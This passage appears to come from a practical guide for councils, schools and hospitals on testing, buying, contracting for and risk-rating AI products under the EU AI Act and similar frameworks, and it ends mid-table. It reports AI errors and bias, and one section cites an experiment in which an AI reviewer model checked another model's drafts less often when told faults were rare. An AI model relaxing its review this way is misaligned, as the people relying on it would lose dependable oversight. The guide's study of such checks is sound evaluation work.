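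The plans for pupils with Black-sounding names tended to be harsher. Gemini advised "consistent non-escalating responses" for Annie but "immediate" responses for Lakeesha, and it gave little specific guidance for Kareem. *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) reports that Robbie Torney, who runs the organisation's AI programmes, had thought the plans for the Black-sounding names "pretty good" when he read them one at a time. The pattern appeared only when he compared the two whole sets, which a teacher who writes three such plans a year could not do.

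Both companies said they couldn't reproduce the result, though Google switched off its shortcut for behaviour plans while it investigated. The published account describes tendencies and gives no error rates, so it's hard to say who is right. The products may also have changed since 2025. A school that runs its own test should save every prompt and answer with the date, so that the provider can't dismiss the result in the same way.

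MagicSchool tells teachers not to enter pupils' names. Following that rule reduces the risk of this kind of bias, but other details can also suggest a pupil's background. To test the essay-feedback assistant, the school could submit versions of an essay that make the same argument but differ in dialect or in whether the writer mentions their church or their mosque.

Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* page advises schools not to use these products for behaviour plans or for the individual education plans that American schools write for pupils with disabilities.

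### Testing the people who check

The providers of all three example products rely on a person to catch mistakes, so the council, school or hospital should also test how often that person catches them. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

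Experience only partly protects people from being misled by an AI product's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a decent product would have.

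Other studies are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review published in September 2026, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the audit of emergency department drafts, five of six physicians removed a splint and a dressing that the AI had invented, and the one who did not was the least experienced.

These results vary too much for a hospital to rely on a catch rate from somebody else's study. *From authoring to editing*, an October 2026 paper, says that studies of AI note-writers in real use mostly measure time and workload, and don't show whether doctors catch errors. It is also unclear whether omissions are harder to spot than other errors. *For the record* suggests they are, but Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

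The council can plant errors of both kinds. It might give social workers 200 summaries of closed or invented cases over a few weeks, with a harmful error in 20 of them, and allow the usual time for checking each one. Staff should know that the trial includes planted errors and that managers won't use the results against anyone. If staff catch 7 of the 20, or 35%, the product gets 3 points for noticing on the four-factor score. If the product makes 400 harmful errors a year, staff will miss about 260 of them.

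The real figure may be worse, because people who expect errors in a trial probably look harder than they will in their everyday work. Beliefs about the error rate do seem to affect how much checkers check, at least when the checkers are AI models. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed drafts by a smaller model, 30% of which were faulty. It made about seven fewer checks on average when told that only 3% were faulty than when told the true rate. If social workers react in the same way, a "low-risk" label could lead them to check less, even though the label depends on their checks.

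In another experiment in the same paper, the AI reviewer caught 32% of faulty drafts with one check, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A council could test whether more checking also helps its social workers by giving one group two minutes to review each summary and another group ten. If only the second group catches most of the errors, the council should subtract those ten minutes from the time the product is supposed to save on each summary.

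### Limits of a local test

A perfect test result can still leave open an error rate of up to 1%. That is far too high when a missing line could leave a child in danger, and no council can score enough summaries to prove a much lower rate. For harms this serious, the product should keep its high severity rating whatever the test finds, and social workers should continue to read the original notes in the cases that matter most.

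A result also applies only to the version tested. The council should record the version, the settings and the date, and repeat the test after a major update. Researchers often don't report which version of a model they tested. According to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, only 27% of 131 studies of AI products that analyse eye images did so.

A provider that knows about the trial may tune the product for it, for example by switching to a more expensive model for a month or adjusting the product's instructions until it handles the trial files well. The council can use an ordinary customer account, avoid telling the provider which files it has chosen, and hold back 100 of them to run after the purchase. A clear drop in quality on those files would need an explanation.

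The hardest problem may be legal, because a silent trial still sends the provider case files and medical records, which are among the most sensitive data a public body holds. The council needs a lawful basis and a data protection assessment before the trial starts. In the United States, a silent trial in a hospital normally also needs approval from an ethics board, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

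Each way around the problem makes the test somewhat less realistic. Rickman kept the London records in a secure environment and couldn't use more powerful computers in the cloud, which was one reason the study left out texts of more than 500 words. But a council buying a summariser cares most about much longer files. For *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, researchers replaced the identifying words in 85 pairs of patient messages and replies so that the text could be used on commercial platforms. Disguising a family's history is harder, because a rare illness and the name of a school may be enough to identify a child.

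Invented files avoid the legal problem, but they are usually tidier than real ones. A council could use them for the first 30 summaries, reject the products that fail even on those, and do the legal work only for the one or two left.

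## Writing the checks into the tender and contract

A provider has the most reason to hand over evidence and agree to a trial before the sale. Afterwards, the council can insist on little beyond what the contract requires. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. Several regretted the terms of a contract only after the product had started to cause harm. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

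### What the buyer can do at each stage

The details depend on local procurement law, but a full purchase usually goes through six stages:

| Stage | What the buyer can do | What becomes difficult afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Market questions | Ask several companies how they would meet the need, and watch demonstrations | Changing what the tender asks for |
| Tender requirements | Make evidence, a trial and the contract terms conditions of bidding | Adding a condition without restarting the competition |
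| Scoring | Reject bids that miss a published pass mark | Rejecting a bid for a reason the tender didn't mention |
| Award | Check the winner's answers, and turn to the runner-up if they are false | Comparing the product with its rivals |
| Contract | Turn the provider's answers into promises | Getting new rights without paying for them |
| Renewal | Retest, renegotiate or leave | Leaving before the next renewal date |

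The buyer should make a first risk rating before talking to any company. M-25-22, a memorandum from the White House budget director, requires US federal agencies to do this (Vought, 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). Without an early rating, sales staff decide what the conversation is about. Johnson and colleagues heard from one team that had bought a chatbot without discussing wrong answers with the supplier.

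The tender should include the draft contract, so that bidders can price its terms and can't claim later that they didn't know about them. It should also describe how the buyer will actually use the product, because bidders will give less useful answers if the tender only asks for "an AI writing tool".

### Ready-made requirements

Public buyers don't have to write their requirements from scratch. But most existing frameworks rely on the supplier's own account of its product, and one of them requires much more when the product is already labelled high-risk.

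The EU has a set of model contract clauses for public buyers of AI. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page describes a full version for high-risk AI and a light version, which buyers can adapt, for everything else. The clauses are optional, and the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is marked as a working document, not an official position. In May 2026, an entry in the OECD's policy database, *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), still described the February 2025 text. That text predates the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, so buyers should check its references to the Act.

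The full clauses largely follow the Act's high-risk requirements, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. The light version covers similar topics, including risk management and human oversight, but only encourages suppliers to provide technical documents, user instructions and logs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. So if the provider has wrongly labelled the summariser low-risk, a council that follows the templates will ask for less of the evidence that could reveal the mistake.

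The council can avoid this by choosing the version that matches its own rating. It should also write out each duty in full. If the contract only requires the provider to "comply with the AI Act", a provider that considers its product low-risk can do very little and still believe it has complied.

Sanchez-Graells also criticises the clauses in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calling the 2025 update "really minor" and finding that the official commentary gives little help with using them. Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* warns that even the light version may be too much for some purchases, such as software that drafts marketing text for staff to check. A school that ensures the essay-feedback assistant has no influence on grades could probably manage with a page of terms.

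In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets standards for generative AI products in schools, whatever the product's risk label. They cover filtering, monitoring, security, privacy and testing, among other things. An update on 19 January 2026 added standards on pupils' cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The department wrote the standards for suppliers and says that schools "may also find them helpful". A supplier can declare its own compliance, as Teachmate (2026), which sells AI software to teachers, did in a table covering each standard. Two of its executives had worked with the department to develop the standards and presumably understand them well, but a school should still test a few of the answers, for example by asking the product for something its filter ought to block.

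The main English framework for health and care software is the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability. The maker fills in the form and the buyer assesses it, according to NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* guidance. A new form with 25% fewer questions replaced the old one in 2026. NHS England doesn't endorse any outside certification for DTAC, so a "DTAC certified" badge shows only that a company was satisfied with the product.

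The DTAC also applies to free trials and to councils that buy technology for social care. But it excludes general-purpose software that "happens to be used in healthcare settings". A hospital might therefore assess a specialist note-writer but not an office assistant that does the same job. Buyers shouldn't rewrite the form, but NHS England lets them add requests on matters the form doesn't cover, so the hospital can ask for test results.

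In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, publishes a fact sheet with 23 questions for suppliers. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed fact sheets in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026). Suppliers were fairly good at describing what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 sheets contained no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and did not describe the test. The coalition mainly checks that suppliers have answered the questions, not that the answers are true.

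The fact sheets are public, which partly explains the gaps. One supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet, and others worried about competitors and legal risk. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. They mention the engineering association IEEE, which has its own AI procurement standard (IEEE 3119), among the groups promoting structured disclosure by suppliers. A council could use the coalition's questions but ask for the answers privately, and require suppliers to answer the questions about performance.

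M-25-22 gives the buyer the largest role. The agency decides whether a use is "high-impact", whatever risk label the supplier has given the product. For any rating, the contract must let the agency evaluate the product regularly. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use test data that it has defined itself. These data should be inaccessible to the supplier and resemble the real cases as closely as possible. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a council can't rely on it, but it can copy these terms.

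The agency's own rating can be wrong too, since a buyer keen on a product has much the same motive as the seller to rate it leniently. The memorandum counts a use as high-impact only if the AI's output is the "primary basis" for an important decision or action, so an agency can avoid the stricter rules by arguing that the product only supports a human decision. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs more risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The EU, by contrast, lists software that screens job applicants as high-risk.

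A newer set of US federal contract rules took effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a June draft of one contract clause on protecting government data in language models. Such a clause is useful, but it wouldn't show whether an AI-written summary leaves out an injury.

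| Framework | What the supplier has to show | Who checks it | Does it ask more of products labelled high-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses | Duties close to the Act's high-risk rules in the full version, fewer in the light one | The buyer | Yes, unless the buyer chooses the version by its own rating |
| English school standards | Safety features, testing and governance | The school, if anyone | No |
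| DTAC | Five areas, with documents | The buyer | No, but it excludes general-purpose software |
| GovAI fact sheet | Answers to 23 questions | The coalition for completeness, the buyer for the rest | No |
| GovAI vendor agreement | An incident plan, repairs, and a way to monitor and audit the product | The buyer | Apparently not |
| M-25-22 | Performance on the agency's own tests | The agency | No, it asks more of uses that the agency rates high-impact |

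### How Ontario scored its note-writers

A buyer can ask for good evidence and then give it almost no weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the Canadian province chose approved suppliers of AI note-writers for doctors. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, first asked suppliers to declare that they met the basic requirements. It then scored them out of 530 points, with a pass mark of 371:

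| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 (30%) | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 (23%) | 83 |
| Security controls and reports | 93 (18%) | 55 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 (4%) | 12 |
| Controls on bias | 10 (2%) | 6 |
| Everything else, including price and note formats | 128 (24%) | 113 |

No criterion had a minimum score at this stage, so a supplier could score zero for accuracy, bias and security and still pass with 407 points. A supplier with no presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else to reach 371.

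Supply Ontario did test accuracy. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. All 20 approved products made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine included invented details, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

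The real performance may have been worse. Suppliers produced the notes on their own premises and sent them in, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best version, although they had to sign a statement that they hadn't edited the notes. Eleven of the approved suppliers sent no outside audit report or security certificate.

The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred only in testing and that medical practitioners always review the notes, according to CJME. Suppliers may have fixed these errors since, and the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that the results apply only to products in use up to summer 2025. But Supply Ontario approved the products despite the errors, and the software didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had checked a note. Doctors who use such products argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the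 test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026) that the reliance on suppliers' unverified statements was a more important finding than the invented text.

Supply Ontario rejected the auditor general's advice to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, because it thought the mandatory first stage and the scores together gave them enough. That argument is weakened by the first stage's reliance on suppliers' own declarations. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores for future AI purchases, which probably matter more than the weights. If accuracy counted for 20% and had no minimum, a supplier could score zero on it and still get 80% overall.

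A hospital should therefore treat accuracy as an entry requirement. Bidders that fail the test are excluded, and the others compete on price, support and whatever else the hospital values. The test also needs more than two recordings. A product that makes a serious mistake in 30% of consultations has a 49% chance of making none in two recordings, but only about a 3% chance of making none in ten. Hospital staff should operate the product themselves or watch it run live.

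### From award to signature

In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, officials had to sign a contract before they could test products that suppliers kept behind a paywall. A council can avoid this by making the award conditional. It names a winner, runs the trial on its own files, and signs the full contract only if the product reaches the published pass mark. If the supplier wants a signature first, the council can sign for a short trial period with a right to leave at the end.

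The provider's tender answers should become part of the contract. Otherwise, under a standard term, the signed document may replace everything the provider said earlier, including its reasons for the low-risk label.

Seven clauses matter most. The periods in the table are suggestions:

| Clause | What it should say | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty on the label | The stated class, the rule and the reasons are correct for the use described in the contract | The provider later claiming that it never intended this use |
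| Notice of changes | The provider gives 30 days' notice of a new model or feature, and new features stay off until the council accepts them | An update that makes the council's test out of date overnight |
| Audit and test rights | The council may test any version on its own cases and share the results | Terms of use that forbid testing or keep the results secret |
| Incident notice | The provider reports serious errors at any customer within three working days | The council learning of a known fault from a family's complaint |
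| Right to re-rate and suspend | The council may raise its own rating and stop using the product, and the fees stop too | Paying for a product that the council considers unsafe |
| Exit without penalty | The council may leave after certain events and take its data in a usable format | Keeping a bad product because leaving costs too much |
| Liability | The provider pays for losses caused by false statements or product errors, up to a realistic limit | A limit so low that the other promises mean little |

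The warranty works only if the contract describes what social workers will really do with the summaries. A provider that is unsure of its label may then refuse to sign, or may ask to exclude the use that worries it. The council would learn something from either response that it couldn't learn from the brochure. The same clause can require the provider to hand over technical documents and disclose known failure modes if the product turns out to be high-risk. The Act wouldn't require this of a provider that has ruled out high-risk uses.

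Thirty days' notice of a new model gives the council time to score another 30 summaries. M-25-22 also encourages agencies to require providers to restore the previous version if a new one fails. A small provider may not be able to promise this, because the model maker can withdraw the old model. In that case the council needs the right to suspend the product without paying.

Some suppliers offer no help with testing. Johnson and colleagues describe a city that wanted to check whether its gunshot detection system still worked, but the supplier provided neither results nor advice, so staff had to invent their own measures. For a product labelled low-risk, the incident clause also has to replace a legal duty that doesn't apply. The clause should use the council's own definition of a harmful error. Otherwise, the supplier may decide that an error wasn't an incident because nobody was injured.

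Providers will probably object most to the right to re-rate and suspend, since a council short of money could use it to stop paying. The contract can address this reasonable worry by listing the grounds for using the right, such as a failed retest, an unannounced change of model, a false answer in the tender or a regulator's investigation. If only one feature is at fault, the council can suspend that feature and pay for the rest.

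Exit rights matter more in long contracts. Some American schools could leave their Evolv contracts only because of a federal settlement, which they wouldn't have needed if their contracts had included an exit clause.

Liability clauses often protect the buyer less than they appear to. Suppose the summariser costs £30,000 a year, the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees, and a family wins £500,000 from the council after a summary leaves out an injury. The council would have to pay the remaining £470,000. A higher limit helps only if the provider can pay it, so the council should ask for proof of insurance. One procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues that an important question is whether the supplier will cover the city if someone sues it for bias.

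### When the supplier says no

A single school may not get all seven clauses, and large suppliers often refuse to change their standard terms. Suppliers refused to tell several of the cities how accuracy differed between demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on city data. Many said the information was their intellectual property.

The outcome depended a good deal on who could stop the purchase. One city required every AI product to pass a review. When a supplier told the city's IT director, Rebecca (a pseudonym), that basic performance information was "proprietary", she rejected the product. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards. A council should therefore decide before the tender who can reject a product.

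If the council can get only some of the clauses, it should probably insist on notice of changes, the right to test the product and the right to end the contract. With these it can discover a problem and leave, even if the provider has promised nothing about the low-risk label. A liability clause applies only after someone has been harmed, and even a large payment may not undo the harm.

A council regains some bargaining power at renewal if it starts the process early enough to have an alternative. If the contract ends in December, a retest in June leaves time for a new tender. M-25-22 applies to renewals as well as new contracts, and it advises agencies to decide what would make them stop using a product, such as higher costs or worse performance. It's easier to agree on such limits before staff depend on the software. If the contract renews automatically, the council will lose this chance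 unless someone has recorded the notice date.

### Purchases that skip the tender

Johnson and colleagues found that most AI products in the seven cities they studied had not come through a formal tender. The cities were mostly large, so their experience may not be typical. But several of the ways they acquired AI without a tender exist almost everywhere.

Staff can use free AI products or buy cheap ones without a tender. Cities typically let employees spend up to a set amount at their own discretion, on the theory that expensive purchases are the risky ones. This works poorly for AI. Summariser subscriptions for twenty social workers at £20 a month each cost £4,800 a year, which might be below a council's threshold, even though the social workers could be putting hundreds of families' files into the product. Nobody negotiates, so the provider's standard terms apply. The same can happen with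 donated products.

A public body can also join a contract that another public body has already signed. This saves a lot of work, but the terms usually stay the same. If the first council accepted the provider's low-risk label without checking it, every council that joins later gets the same label and a contract that lacks the same clauses.

AI features that appear in software the organisation already has are the hardest to control. Several cities struggled to switch off such features in software they couldn't do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. In England, Olivia Bailey, a junior education minister, answered a parliamentary question in April 2026 about whether her department was taking steps to ensure that schools and parents consent to AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace for Education. According to Parallel Parliament's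 *Primary Education* (2026), her answer referred to the product safety standards, which are addressed mainly to suppliers. M-25-22 doesn't fully cover such features either, because it exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

In every software contract, even those unrelated to AI, a school can include one sentence barring the supplier from switching on a new AI feature without the school's written consent. For contracts already signed, someone has to read the update notices and check the settings.

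Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from the purchasing process, so it could also cover free and cheap products. One of them built the review into the online system that staff already used for purchases, and was fairly confident that this would catch AI products. Another city put all AI products, even donated ones, through a central review. A small council could use the half-day check of the brochure, terms and reasoning as its review, whatever the product's price.

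Written rules may not change much if staff find other products more convenient. Between April and August 2025, Ontario's approved chatbot, Microsoft Copilot Chat, accounted for only 6% of civil servants' use of popular generative AI sites. Civil servants visited 400 AI websites, and a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them unsafe. The ministry has since blocked high-risk sites and run more training sessions on the approved chatbot, which it says now has about 23,000 users a month. An Ontario hospital also had a privacy breach in September 2024, when a former employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

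## Acting on a higher rating and keeping it current

A deployer that rates a product as riskier than its provider does has five main options. It can refuse the product, narrow its use, apply high-risk safeguards voluntarily, ask the provider to change the label, or report the provider to a regulator. It will usually need more than one, because a request to the provider or a complaint to the regulator can take months to have any effect, and the product goes on handling people's cases in the meantime.

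### Choosing what to do

Refusal makes most sense when a mistake could do grave harm, staff would rarely notice it, and no affordable safeguard would change that. The council should compare the summariser with what social workers would do without it. If they would read the whole file, refusing the product only loses the time it would have saved, but if they would skip the file for lack of time, refusal could leave families worse off. Some staff may also turn to a free, unchecked chatbot instead.

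Limiting what a product is used for often removes most of the risk. In the earlier example of a summariser that did badly on long files, the council could cut the rate of serious omissions from about 18% to 1% by using the product only for short files. But it would lose most of the time savings, since long files take longest to read. Blocking long files in the software will probably work better than relying on staff to remember a rule.

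High-risk safeguards are the duties that the AI Act will place on deployers of high-risk products, such as putting trained people in charge of oversight, monitoring the product, keeping its logs for at least six months and telling people when it helps to make decisions about them. A hospital can do most of this now without anyone's permission. If a regulator later overturns the product's low-risk label, the hospital will already have done much of what the Act requires of it. It can't take on the provider's duties, such as redesigning a product that keeps missing allergies.

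Asking the provider to relabel the product takes only a letter, and a correction would also help other customers. The letter should quote the sentence in the brochure that conflicts with the label and name the Annex III entry that sentence seems to match. A deployer that isn't sure of its reading can first ask the AI Act service desk or the national regulator, both of which the European Commission recommends in cases of doubt.

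The provider may respond by deleting the sentence and keeping the label. That could make the label correct, but it would weaken the legal position of a school that relied on the sentence, as explained below.

Reporting a product to the regulator makes most sense when the provider won't change a label that seems clearly wrong and other organisations also use the product. Only a regulator can force a correction. A complaint won't protect anyone soon, so the deployer should limit or stop its own use first.

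### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(c) of the Act, a deployer becomes the provider if it starts using a low-risk product for a high-risk purpose, but not if it only disagrees with the maker's risk label.

The difference may be hard to see in an organisation's records, where both cases might appear as "treated as high-risk". The organisation could therefore write, "We rate this product high under our own policy, and we use it only for the purpose the provider describes."

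A deployer that does change the purpose takes on the provider's duties under Article 16. It has to write technical documentation, run a quality management system, assess the product against the high-risk requirements and register it. Few schools could afford this, given the earlier estimate that it costs a small firm at least €216,000 in the first year. The original company no longer counts as the provider "of that specific AI system", according to the European Commission's text of the amended article.

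A school that changes a product's purpose probably can't use a contract to hand the resulting duties back to the supplier. Article 25 lets the parties agree on a different division of duties when a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk product, but it has no such wording for a changed purpose.

Article 25 applies to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027. Until then, a school that uses the assistant for grading doesn't take on a provider's duties, but it should stop using it that way or find a suitable product before that date. The school might have longer under the grace period for older products, but it's unclear how that period applies to a product whose purpose a customer has changed.

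### The school example, both ways

Suppose first that the supplier promised in its brochure that the essay-feedback assistant would "take the work out of end-of-term grades". The school bought it for that reason, and teachers now base grades on its reports. Grading was part of the intended purpose from the start, so the school hasn't changed that purpose and remains a deployer. The supplier's low-risk label is wrong, whatever its terms say about grading.

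The school should save a dated copy of the brochure, since the supplier may change it, and ask for a corrected label. From December 2027 it will have the duties of a deployer of a high-risk product, including the fundamental rights assessment if it is a public body. The school would be wise to have teachers set grades without the reports until it has tested them.

Suppose the brochure, the user guide and the terms all say that the assistant must not influence grades, but teachers use its reports for grading anyway. The supplier's label is correct. If the school approved the practice, for instance in its marking policy, it has changed the assistant's purpose and will probably become the provider. It would have no right to the supplier's technical documents, and it may also have broken its contract.

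It's less clear what happens if two teachers do this against the school's instructions, because the draft guidelines don't specify when an employee's misuse becomes the organisation's new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question. In the meantime, the school should stop the practice as soon as it finds out, switch off the reports if possible, and have someone re-mark the affected essays without them. If managers know and do nothing, the school will find it harder to argue that it never adopted the use.

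If the school complains about the brochure, the supplier may remove the promise and forbid grading in all its material. A school that then keeps grading with the next version of the product may be changing the product's purpose. It should ask the supplier to confirm in writing which uses the existing contract covers.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their makers often describe no particular use. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that the user defines the intended purpose of such a product and so may take on a provider's duties. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which refers to the use intended by the provider. DLA Piper also recognises a complication in the Commission's draft, which treats a broadly marketed assistant as meant for high-risk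 uses.

If the final version keeps the draft's approach, a school that grades with such an assistant would remain a deployer unless the maker had clearly ruled out grading. A cautious school shouldn't rely on remaining a deployer yet.

### Reporting a provider

Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. A parent or nurse can therefore complain without waiting for the school or hospital. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't require it to investigate each one.

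If a provider claims the exemption, a good complaint can give the authority the "sufficient reason" that obliges it to re-examine the label under Article 80. The council should send the label, dated sales material, a description of how staff use the product and any test results, with personal details removed. If the authority finds the product high-risk and the provider doesn't correct it in time, the authority can restrict it or take it off the market, so a council that complains should be ready to work without it.

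The fines for misclassification may deter large companies more than small ones. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026), a trade press article, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms.

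A company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore face a fine of at most €60,000 for one breach, well below the estimated €216,000 cost of its first year of compliance. The maximum fine exceeds that cost only if turnover is above €7.2 million. For a small provider, the threat of losing the product's market is probably a stronger reason than the fine to classify the product correctly.

Each EU country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, which matters to a school that has become a provider.

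### Which regulator gets the complaint

Since the 2026 amendment, the regulator responsible for a complaint about a product may depend on who made the underlying model. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most products whose maker also developed the model. The exceptions include medical devices and systems used in critical infrastructure. National authorities remain responsible for most other products.

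| Complaint | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Google labels its own Gemini assistant wrongly | AI Office |
| A small firm wrongly labels an essay assistant that runs on Gemini | National authority |
| A model maker wrongly labels its own note-writer, which is a medical device | National authority |
| A school uses Google's assistant unlawfully | National authority, because the school is only a deployer |
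| A model maker withholds documents it owes a council that built a chatbot on its model | AI Office, through a separate channel |

The last route is for organisations that build their own AI systems on another company's model, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* page. A council that has only bought a finished product can't use this route.

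The split could produce inconsistent results, since two essay assistants with the same model and features may have different regulators. To limit this, the law requires the regulators to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. If a national authority is investigating a small firm's high-risk product and can't get information about the underlying model, the AI Office can obtain it and must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

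A complaint to the AI Office must name the country where the problem occurred and describe the suspected breach in detail. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page says the AI Office treats complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous ones through the tool's form. If another body is responsible for the complaint, the AI Office will tell the sender and may, with their consent, forward it to a national authority. A council that isn't sure which regulator is responsible should give that consent.

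Confidentiality is limited because a company under investigation can see parts of the AI Office's file, under the amended rules reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A council that depends on the provider's goodwill should assume that the provider may work out who complained.

People with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously through another form. It's unclear whether a deployer's staff can use it, because the European Commission's complaints page mentions them but its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page mentions only people connected to providers.

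A complaint about a label is unlikely to achieve much before December 2027, but complaints about products that break the Act's bans can already have an effect. For example, a school could report a product that uses pupils' faces to infer their emotions, which the Act has banned in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside the EU, a British hospital can report problems with a medical device to the MHRA, and an American school can report false advertising to the FTC.

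### Duties that don't depend on the label

A low-risk label doesn't change an organisation's duties under data protection law. In the EU and Britain, an organisation has to do a data protection assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The council's summariser would almost certainly need one, because it processes sensitive information about vulnerable people. The council also has to review the assessment if the risk changes, for example because the provider starts sending case notes to another company's model.

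Equality law also applies to every product. It generally covers practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, even unintentionally. If the summariser plays down women's needs and managers rely on its summaries, the council can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that a supplier wrote the software. British public bodies have a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality, which is difficult if they have never tested for bias.

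Testing for bias sometimes requires data about people's health, ethnicity or religion. Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed deployers of any AI system to use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The European Parliament and Council gave the example of software for assessing permit applications, whose bias could shut some groups out of public services.

The conditions are strict. The deployer must show that invented or anonymised data wouldn't be good enough, and it must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. It must also prevent "other parties" from accessing the data. This could be a problem for a council that tests a cloud product, since the test sends the files to the provider. It's unclear whether a provider working on the council's instructions counts as another party, so the council should get legal advice or use invented files.

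The Act's duty on AI literacy, meaning staff's ability to use AI sensibly, also applies to all deployers. Before the 2026 amendment, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could, but now they only have to take measures to support its development. A short training session with examples of the product's own mistakes would probably meet much of this duty.

Professional duties don't change. A doctor who signs a note is responsible for its contents, and a social worker must be able to justify a decision without blaming an omission in the summary. If staff can't meet these duties in the time they have, the organisation should allow more time for checking or stop using the product for that work.

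### Does a higher rating increase liability?

Managers may worry that a written high rating will be used against them. If the summariser leaves out an injury and a child comes to harm, the family's lawyers could cite the rating as proof that the council knew of the danger. Journalists might obtain the rating through a freedom of information request.

A council may reasonably worry that a recorded high rating will be used against it, but ignorance is usually a poor defence. In negligence cases, courts commonly consider what a careful organisation should have known, so a council that never assessed the product can still lose. A record can also help the council if it shows that staff found a risk and took sensible steps to reduce it, but the council is probably in the worst position if it records a high rating and changes nothing.

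Some invented figures show how the incentives work. Suppose a successful claim costs the council £500,000:

| What the council does | Chance of serious harm in a year | Chance that the family wins | Expected cost of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check the product | 4% | 50% | £10,000 |
| Records a high rating and adds safeguards | 1% | 50% | £2,500 |
| Records a high rating and changes nothing | 4% | 80% | £16,000 |

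Checking and then acting reduces the expected cost by £7,500 a year. But if the safeguards cost £12,000 a year, a council that thought only about lawsuits would save money by not checking. Liability can therefore discourage checks, especially in organisations that know they can't afford to act on the results. This calculation leaves out the harm to the child, which is the main reason to check.

Data protection law already requires a written assessment for a product like this, so the council has less freedom to avoid assessing it than the table suggests. It can reduce the legal risk by recording a decision with every high rating. The entry should name the safeguards, the person responsible and a deadline, and explain why the council rejected other options. If the safeguards aren't in place by the deadline, the council should stop using the product for the affected work until they are.

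### Events that reopen the rating

A rating describes one version of a product and one way of using it. Six events should prompt a new look:

| Event | What may have changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
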